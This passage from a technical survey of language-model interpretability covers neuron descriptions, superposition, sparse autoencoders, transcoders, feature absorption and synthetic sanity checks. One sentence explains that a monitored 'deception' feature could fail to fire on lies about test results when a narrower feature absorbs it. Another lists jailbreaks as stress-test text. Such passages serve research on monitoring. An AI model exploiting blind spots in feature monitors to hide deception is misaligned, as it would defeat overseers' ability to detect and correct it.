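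The same experiment directly tests what happens when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata trained versions that differed 300-fold in size. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut the layer containing the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network, which has no path around that layer. All ten remaining neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, merging what had been ten detectors for different angles, and two responded to round shapes.

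These results contradict a simple version of the superposition hypothesis, in which any network with too few neurons starts to combine unrelated features in the same neurons. They do not contradict the toy models, because training penalised those models for failing to recover each feature on a fixed list, so a coarser feature was never an adequate substitute. An image classifier has to get the category right, and it can often do that with a feature for "some kind of curve". It is less clear whether a language model can rely on coarser concepts as easily, because it has to predict the exact next word, and a feature for "some city in France" is not specific enough to predict "Lyon".

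### Where one job ends

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to curves facing upwards, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. *Curve Detectors* suggests that the neuron instead detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Describing it as a detector of tilted circles reduces its three jobs to one. Because it is usually possible to find a label broad enough to give a neuron one job, a label should count only if it predicts new cases. "Tilted circle" predicts that the neuron will fire for a hoop lying on the ground, which a list of three curve angles would not.

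Whether a neuron detects one thing or several also depends on the cut-off for weak activations. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and Trump's associates, and a *Titanic* neuron that responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. Cammarata thinks a single score is not very important, and included one because early readers felt lost without it.

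The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 therefore cannot be compared directly. The models changed from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, the tools improved, and the standard changed from predicting a neuron's activations to whether the neuron has one main job. The 90% figure would be more persuasive if several people who did not know the hypothesis being tested applied a written rule for "one job" to a random sample of neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

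### Switching off the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues, four of them Cammarata's colleagues and one Cammarata, avoided some of these difficulties by asking what neurons do inside a model. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose neurons have the two sets of input weights mentioned earlier. Let z be the residual stream when it reaches the layer. The neuron computes two sums, one with its gate weights and one with its other ("up") weights, and multiplies them after putting the first through a nonlinearity called SiLU:

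$$g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot z, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot z, \qquad a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\times u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. Four cases show the effect:

| Gate sum g | Up sum u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
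| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate sum is positive, the gate opens, and the sign of the up sum determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. Positive and negative activations can have related meanings. Choi and colleagues found a neuron with its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and its lowest on Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

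Most activations are close to zero. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of them to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. If this is right, weak activations, which every description has trouble explaining, have little effect on the model, so a description that covers only strong ones misses little that matters.

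However, an average rise in loss does not show how the errors are distributed across tokens. If the normal loss is 2 nats, a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 nats per token. Spread evenly, this lowers the probability of each correct next token by about 6%. The average would be the same if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the model gave the hundredth a probability 330 times too low. Someone interested in rare behaviour would need to know which had happened.

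The 92.2% figure also leaves out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and one shared expert always runs. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert unchanged. inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too and found that about 18% of the active neurons remained under the same rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit. The model is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% figure suggests.

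Even a small share can be a lot of neurons. In inneratom-ai's tests, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token to stay within the limit. At one description per second, reading about the neurons for a single token would take 79 hours. Far fewer neurons may matter for one particular output, which is the premise of Arora and colleagues' work on circuits.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only one kind of token, every neuron in that expert will fire only on that kind. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. inneratom-ai did not repeat the test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of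 expert depends much less on the token, and warns that the result may not carry over.

### Modes, and descriptions that make predictions

Tigges and colleagues grouped the texts that activate a neuron by how the model uses the neuron. For each text, they traced which earlier neurons had activated it and which later ones used its output. They then clustered the texts with similar patterns, even if the texts looked unrelated, and called each cluster a mode. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had already used a related idea to split polysemantic neurons into purer features according to the circuits that produce them.

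Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. The others have a small number of modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a short description can cover a neuron's important activations. Counting modes replaces a judgement about meaning with a measurement, but someone still has to decide how similar two patterns must be to count as the same mode. A looser threshold would produce fewer modes and make neurons appear simpler.

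AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison because even a vague description can pass the test. For a neuron that fires on passages about Colorado, the description "the western United States" would separate those passages from almost all random text, but not from passages about Utah. Errors also matter more when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000. The judge would usually find that passage, but would also wrongly flag about 50 of the other 999, so in a large body of text only about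 one in 51 flagged passages would be correct. A better test would compare passages that activate the neuron with similar passages on the same subject that don't.

Simulation is a more demanding test. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions. They then replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed token by token from the description alone. Where the neuron fires strongly, the guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage. If ablation did 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 were recoverable, the guesses would undo about 5.8. This tests the part of a neuron's behaviour that the model depends on, and near misses anywhere in the text count against the description. The result does not cover weak activations, and it concerns one neuron at a time, with all the others intact. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, their errors could accumulate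 from layer to layer.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This rules out the possibility that the descriptions merely repeat features of the examples they came from. But because the new texts contain more of what the descriptions already mention, they are unlikely to reveal an unsuspected second function.

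### What a neuron adds to the stream

Some neurons seem to have a second, unrelated function until researchers look at their output. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron seemed to fire in unrelated passages, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The tool used to assess those passages had used only the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap relied mainly on neurons' outputs. They used a readout called the J-lens to turn each neuron's output vector into words, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

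The "John" neuron shows how much this can add. Its automatic description, from Choi and colleagues' method, covers the inputs that activate the neuron but doesn't include John. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it subtracts its output vector, which makes "John" more likely.

A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector. If that vector mixed cats and cars, the neuron would push the model towards both each time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel whichever was wrong. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing on the output side. However, the result depends on the readout, which could miss a contribution that favours no particular word. A neuron that tracked how deeply a sentence was nested inside brackets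 might make such a contribution.

A neuron with a single clear output can still respond to varied inputs. Someone who used the "John" neuron to detect password cracking would also flag Bible study discussions. Whether the inputs or the output matter more depends on the purpose, and Shone and Dunlap consider both when they test neurons on safety tasks.

Shone and Dunlap also answered two older objections. Earlier work had suggested that the same vector means different things in different layers, so that each layer would need its own catalogue. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. The other objection was that no single neuron holds a fact. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but the neurons involved generally stand for related concepts. To take an imaginary case, the answer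 "Paris" to a question about the Eiffel Tower might depend on neurons for France, capital cities and landmarks. A catalogue would describe these neurons but have no entry for the fact itself, so a reader would still have to combine their effects to explain the answer.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, also compare neurons with the model's vocabulary, using only the weights and without running any text. They observe that a neuron with one coherent meaning gives a few words far higher scores than the rest. Their approach begins much like Shone and Dunlap's, but they then split the neuron into parts by looking for rotations of its weights that sharpen this pattern. The two results are compatible, since a neuron with one dominant effect can also have smaller ones, but the two groups disagree about whether the smaller ones are worth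 a separate entry.

### Superposition after the neuron studies

Two months before Cammarata's essay, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) restated the standard view that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on context. The modes described by Tigges and colleagues and the 1% figure from Shone and Dunlap are both evidence against this view as a description of the typical neuron, at least when it fires strongly.

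Turner and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if every neuron had only one function. Units in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which is too narrow to give each connection its own channel. Some pairs of units therefore have a large virtual weight between them that is useless or harmful. They call these interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, researchers had found that many virtual weights between learned features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Neurons write to the same stream, so they should have the same problem. Someone with perfect descriptions of two neurons could see a strong connection between them and base an explanation on it, even though the connection plays no part in anything the model does.

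Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects a well-trained model with no spare capacity to use superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Superposition is needed much more in the stream, because many layers of neurons write to the same few thousand numbers. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and using neurons to correct the errors would probably lose more than it gained. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a network's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If features greatly outnumbered neurons, one would expect it to find more.

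This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. The neuron studies found little arbitrary mixing in the layers where the model has the most units, but the residual stream is the kind of small space in which toy networks learned to overlap their features. The stream may therefore not be readable even if the neurons are, so other methods are still useful for studying it.

### Texts and layers that the studies leave out

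All of these results come from particular collections of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the two Goodfire publications, the main complaint is that people want interpretability for the situations that nobody expected. An explanation that works on ordinary web text could fail there. The essay names some kinds of text that would make a better test:

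- prompts with an invented pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as the observations from a randomly generated puzzle
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers stress during training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

Even a large collection of text can miss a neuron's second trigger. If the trigger occurs once in every 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, a collection of ten billion tokens would have about a 10% chance of including it. Yet a person who knew the trigger could type it at any time, and people write jailbreaks because they are unusual text. Researchers could look for such triggers by optimising inputs to activate a neuron while avoiding its known meaning, much as the study of curve detectors rewarded variety in its optimised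 images.

testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard: an explanation of what the model will do should be more informative than reading the prompt. Many neuron descriptions would struggle to meet it. Learning that a Colorado neuron fired on a passage about Denver adds little to the passage. The "John" neuron does better, because it tells the reader what the model is about to write.

These studies of language models also leave out attention. They describe MLP neurons, each of which receives only the residual stream of one token. In the question about the fourth Gospel, the word "Gospel" may be several tokens before the point where the model has to answer, so attention heads must bring that information forward before the "John" neuron can fire. The judge in Tigges and colleagues' detection test reads the whole passage, so it can use a description to predict the neuron correctly even if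 the description omits how the information reached the neuron. If the heads failed to pass the information on, the judge would wrongly predict that the neuron fires.

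## Dictionaries of features learned from large models

The residual stream has no natural units like the neurons of an MLP layer, so researchers cataloguing its features must first find the directions that represent them. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers also trained SAEs on neurons' activations, because most of the field then considered single neurons too polysemantic to interpret.

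### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector and calculates a strength for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following version on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

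Here x is the activation, e holds the encoder's weights for a feature, d is the feature's direction, and b and c are offsets. Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and offsets to make this loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to each feature's strength, which pushes the SAE to leave most features at zero. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

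Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The first two features rebuild the activation exactly at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds it alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so using it gives a lower loss. But the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the feature's strength, a fault known as shrinkage. If λ is 1 and the third feature has strength f, the loss is (5 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 4.5 rather than 5.

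The encoder also has to keep the first two features off. If each feature's strength were how far the activation extends in that feature's direction, the strengths would be 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder would return (6, 8), twice the true activation. This is why the encoder has its own weights. With encoder weights of (1, −0.75), for example, the first feature has strength 3 on the activation (3, 0) but 0 on (3, 4).

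*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 and strengths of 3, 4 and 5, TopK keeps only the third feature, and the decoder returns (3, 4) exactly. TopK needs no penalty and so causes no shrinkage, but it gives every token the same number of features, whether the token is a full stop or a difficult technical term.

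A third rule, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold. Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. A threshold of 4.5 would also keep only the third feature here. The number of active features can vary between tokens. The penalty depends on how many features are active instead of how strong they are.

### Transcoders and automatic labels

A transcoder has the same encoder, sparsity rule and decoder as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. While an SAE feature records that something is present in a vector, a transcoder feature describes a step of computation, in which a pattern in the input causes a particular vector to be added to the residual stream. An ordinary neuron also adds a vector in response to a pattern, so a transcoder in effect replaces a layer of neurons with a larger layer in which fewer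 units are active at once. Researchers can then trace influences through the replacement layer.

Neither method produces labels. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had a language model write them and, as in the neuron studies, scored each label by how well it predicted activations on new text. In a second test, the model used the label to judge which words a feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

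Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model grade how well texts that activated a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet matched the feature's label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. For four features chosen for their simple meanings, texts that activated the feature strongly nearly always matched, while those that activated it weakly matched less well. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature fires. They found it harder to test whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

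A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" received a high score under an earlier scoring method, although it wrongly implies that the feature will fire on "bus stop". This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become narrower.

The most direct test would be to replace every feature's strength with a prediction from its label and measure how well the model still works. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues tried a cheaper version on GPT-2, using short patterns of words with gaps as labels. The model then predicted text better than a baseline based only on which pairs of tokens go together. That baseline is weak, but the labels were also limited, since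 such patterns can't express most of what a sentence can.

### Three studies at increasing scale

Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, about the smallest that has an MLP layer. They trained SAEs on eight billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. Its median feature scored 12 on the 14-point interpretability scale, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

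One feature fires on Arabic script. Arabic script accounts for only 0.13% of the training tokens, but it makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed a unit for Arabic.

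The researchers measured how much of the layer the dictionary captured by running the model with the SAE's output in place of the real activations. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, and the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%.

It was unclear whether this would work on a model that people used. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, meaning that its squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

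Some of the features are surprisingly abstract. One fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, on division by zero and on many other bugs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced this feature to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message.

Many of the features in the larger dictionaries never fired. Researchers call a feature dead if it stays at zero across ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They greatly reduced the number of dead features by initializing each feature's encoder weights in line with its direction and by training dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

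| Model | Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Gao and colleagues also reported the damage to the model differently. The usual measure is the share of the loss recovered compared with setting the residual stream to zero. Even a poor dictionary scores well on it, because a model with an empty stream can barely predict anything. Their largest dictionary scores 98.2%. If the normal loss were 2 nats per token and emptying the stream raised it to 12, that score would still mean an extra 0.18 nats, enough to lower the probability of each correct token by about 16%.

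When the dictionary's output replaced the residual stream at a single point, five-sixths of the way through the network, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained from scratch with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A catalogue of the whole model would need dictionaries at many layers, and their errors could add up.

### Whether more features close the gap

Larger dictionaries have features that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept depends mostly on how often the concept comes up. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary has features for only about 60% of them.

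Templeton and colleagues measured how a dictionary's chance of having a feature for a concept depends on how often the concept is mentioned, using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, and the training data would have to grow in proportion.

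The test for dead features would usually count a working feature as dead if it represented something mentioned only once in 100 million tokens, because the feature would be unlikely to activate in a sample of ten million. However, a dictionary can describe a concept without a separate feature for it. Features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but a reader searching the dictionary for New York would have to know which combination to look for.

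If missing concepts were the only problem, the error should fall towards zero as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues found that it does not. They fitted a formula to the errors of many dictionaries trained on GPT-4. With 128 active features per token and n features in total, the unexplained share of the variance comes to roughly:

$$2.14\, n^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

The fitted curve gives an error of 28% for a million features, 23% for 16 million and 20% for a billion. The error never falls below 18%, however large the dictionary. Doubling the number of active features lowers that floor by only about 6%. These figures are extrapolations, but the curve fits much worse without a floor. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise.

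Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error they could predict by multiplying the original activation by a fixed matrix. They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models. If an SAE lacks a feature for a London borough, for example, its error on texts about that borough should include the missing feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A weighted sum of the activation's entries can estimate that strength, so a matrix can predict this part of the error.

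The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries were picking up features that smaller ones missed. But in the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries that had very different sizes but the same number of active features. Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

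Engels and colleagues think the unpredictable part contains few undiscovered features. When they trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% unexplained, against 54% for the other, and a language model's explanations of its features were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are small. Weighted sums are also noisy when many directions overlap, so some missing features may have ended up in the unpredictable part. A better method for choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly but barely changed this part, so the encoder is not its main cause. Some of the unpredictable part may come from features that vary along a curve and need several dimensions.

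Putting either part back into the stream repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so a catalogue that leaves out the unpredictable part omits something the model uses.

### How one direction can hide the error

Variance explained can also be misleading. In many models, a few tokens, often including the first in the text, have enormous values in a few dimensions. These massive activations give attention heads somewhere to attend when nothing else is relevant. They can put up to 99.9% of the residual stream's variance along a single direction, so an SAE that reproduces this direction gets a nearly perfect score however poorly it reconstructs the rest.

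Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two. If w is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, the unexplained fraction is:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but failed to explain a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. This failure barely lowers the total because everything outside that direction made up only about 0.11% of the variance. The dominant direction also makes rankings of features by importance less consistent, because SAEs trained from different random initializations reconstruct it from different features.

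Delisle and Tan propose a simple fix, which is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error on the other directions by about a third, from 33% to 22%. Most improvements in the other models were under 5%, so a substantial error remains.

This fault probably does not explain the floor that Gao and colleagues or Engels and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training, which largely removes the effect. In the published dictionaries that Engels and colleagues used, the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2 to 5% larger than the reported error. A variance score above 99% is still a reason to be wary of any dictionary.

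### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, some of its new features subdivide old ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one San Francisco feature, the next has two, and the largest has eleven, each more specific. Splitting makes the dictionary longer and leaves open how finely to divide a concept, but people can still group the narrow features into a broad category.

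Feature absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that are hard to see. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature whose direction included a component for "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature removed the model's main evidence that the word begins with S, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed only the S component.

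The SAE's loss causes this. "Short" always begins with S, so the SAE could represent it with two features, one for the word and one for the initial S. If their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, two features at strength 1 add 2λ to the penalty. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single feature for it adds only 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the single feature. The SAE still uses the S feature for other words, but training turns it off for "short". TopK also favours the combined feature, because it takes up one of the k places instead of two.

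Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but it absorbed the broader feature when one could occur only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so making a dictionary bigger improves coverage but worsens absorption.

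Absorption also limits what a reader can learn from a feature's label. Labels are usually based on texts where the feature fires, and these don't show the cases where it should have fired but didn't. For example, if someone monitors a feature labelled "deception", and a narrower feature for lying about test results has absorbed part of it, the monitored feature would not fire on those lies.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the best-known attempt at a remedy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) explains that the features come in a fixed order and that training adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries. The first might contain 1,000 features, the second those 1,000 and 3,000 more, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If "starts with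 S" is in the first dictionary and the "short" feature is only in later ones, the first has to represent the word "short" without that feature. The S feature therefore has to fire, and the incentive to leave a gap mostly disappears.

According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduce splitting and absorption and reconstruct activations about as well as other designs. But they take more computing power, still contain redundant features, and do not reliably find the same features each time they are trained. Martin-Linares and Ling repeatedly trained such SAEs on one layer of a Gemma 2 model, each time carrying over only the features that mattered most to the model's predictions. From a dictionary of about 65,000 features, they ended up with a core of 197 that had survived the last two of seven rounds. This core could be a useful starting point for a catalogue, but it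 leaves out the rare concepts that large dictionaries were built to capture.

Researchers still measure progress on these faults mainly by testing features for words' first letters, because the right answer is known for every word. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another way to learn broad and narrow features together, uses the same task. It counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, is above 0.4. A feature that never fired wrongly would pass if it caught just over a quarter of the words that start with its letter. Spelling is also an unusually tidy hierarchy, and less is known about absorption in concepts like deception, where people disagree about which texts count.

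### Transcoder features that are neurons

The case for learned dictionaries rested on the belief that neurons are poor units of analysis. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder weights and output direction both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.02 for random ones in a space of 2,500 dimensions, so such matches are very unlikely to be accidental.

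In late layers, neuron features account for over half of all feature activations, even though they make up a much smaller share of the dictionary, because they fire over ten times as often as other features on average. They are rare in early layers. Their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the smallest Gemma model studied to 83% in the largest. The transcoders stayed the same size while the models gained neurons, which explains why neuron features take up more of the dictionary in larger models.

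Three tests suggest that most of the transcoder's usefulness comes from the neuron features. The first compares how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder for a late layer of Gemma 3 4B scored only about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. The whole transcoder's score is poor, since an explanation of a layer should predict how the layer reacts to changes. But the test covers only very small changes, and larger ones could give a different result.

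In the second test, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in the layer and corrected the output with one learned matrix, without a transcoder. This method preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

The third test measured how far features had moved during training. In TopK transcoders, most neuron features ended up in entirely different directions from their random starting ones, while many of the other features had barely moved. In a transcoder with the JumpReLU rule, however, most live features of both kinds moved. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder weights at neurons' input directions, 92% of features remained aligned with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The number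 of neuron features in a dictionary therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

Apart from the neuron features, many features change from one training run to the next, but some recur. In the widest transcoder, with about a million features, 22,000 had a close match in a second run, and only 10,500 of those were neuron features. The other 11,500 recur without copying a neuron, up from about 2,200 in the narrowest transcoder. They account for only about 3% of activations, but larger dictionaries are supposed to find rare features.

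Some of the remaining features clearly have meanings that no single neuron has. The researchers tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of them, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most, while the best neuron almost never did. The model also used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such combinations as units. Splitting and absorption did not appear in their transcoders under ordinary training.

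The finding applies best to the later MLP layers of models without separate experts. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model matched 20% of the two-word phrases, perhaps because such models have many more neurons. The finding also does not show whether dictionaries are needed for the residual stream. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activations. Linsefors's view that superposition occurs in the stream but not among the neurons would explain both results. But a stream feature could also be the sum of several readable neurons with related meanings. It would then match none of them closely, even without superposition.

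## Controlled tests of whether the features found are real

A stream feature that matches no neuron may be something the model uses, or it may be a product of the method that found it. Similar texts tend to produce similar activations, so the 15 texts that lie furthest along a random direction in a model's activation space will often have something in common, and a language model can usually describe it. That description may predict which new texts lie far along the direction, even though the model being studied might never use that direction.

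Researchers can expose this problem with a control, running the same procedure on data where they already know the answer or on a network with no features to find. An interpretability score of 0.90 is impressive if a meaningless dictionary scores 0.50, but much less so if that dictionary scores 0.87.

### Data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, at varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features per input, to match the data. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some direction in the SAE's dictionary was above 0.8. The researchers tested TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the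 largest strengths across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's hard limit on how many detectors can be active on each input makes training less likely to settle on a different set of directions.

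Features in real models probably differ greatly in how often they occur. In a second test, the most common feature appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. An SAE can therefore learn those, approximate the rest with the directions it has, and still get a respectable reconstruction score. TopK found about five times as many true features as the others but scored no better, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide to which dictionary is right.

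The test is harsh because the active features add a lot of noise. By the earlier calculation, 20 active features in 100 dimensions add noise of about 0.45 to the reading of another feature, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. However, the features occur independently, which makes the test easier.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic version with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever", for example, can be active only if "dog" is. They call it a lower-bound test because a design that fails on data made entirely of sparse directions is unlikely to work on a real language model. No design they tried was perfect. Matching Pursuit, which chooses its features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, reconstructed the data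 well by fitting the interference between features instead of learning the features.

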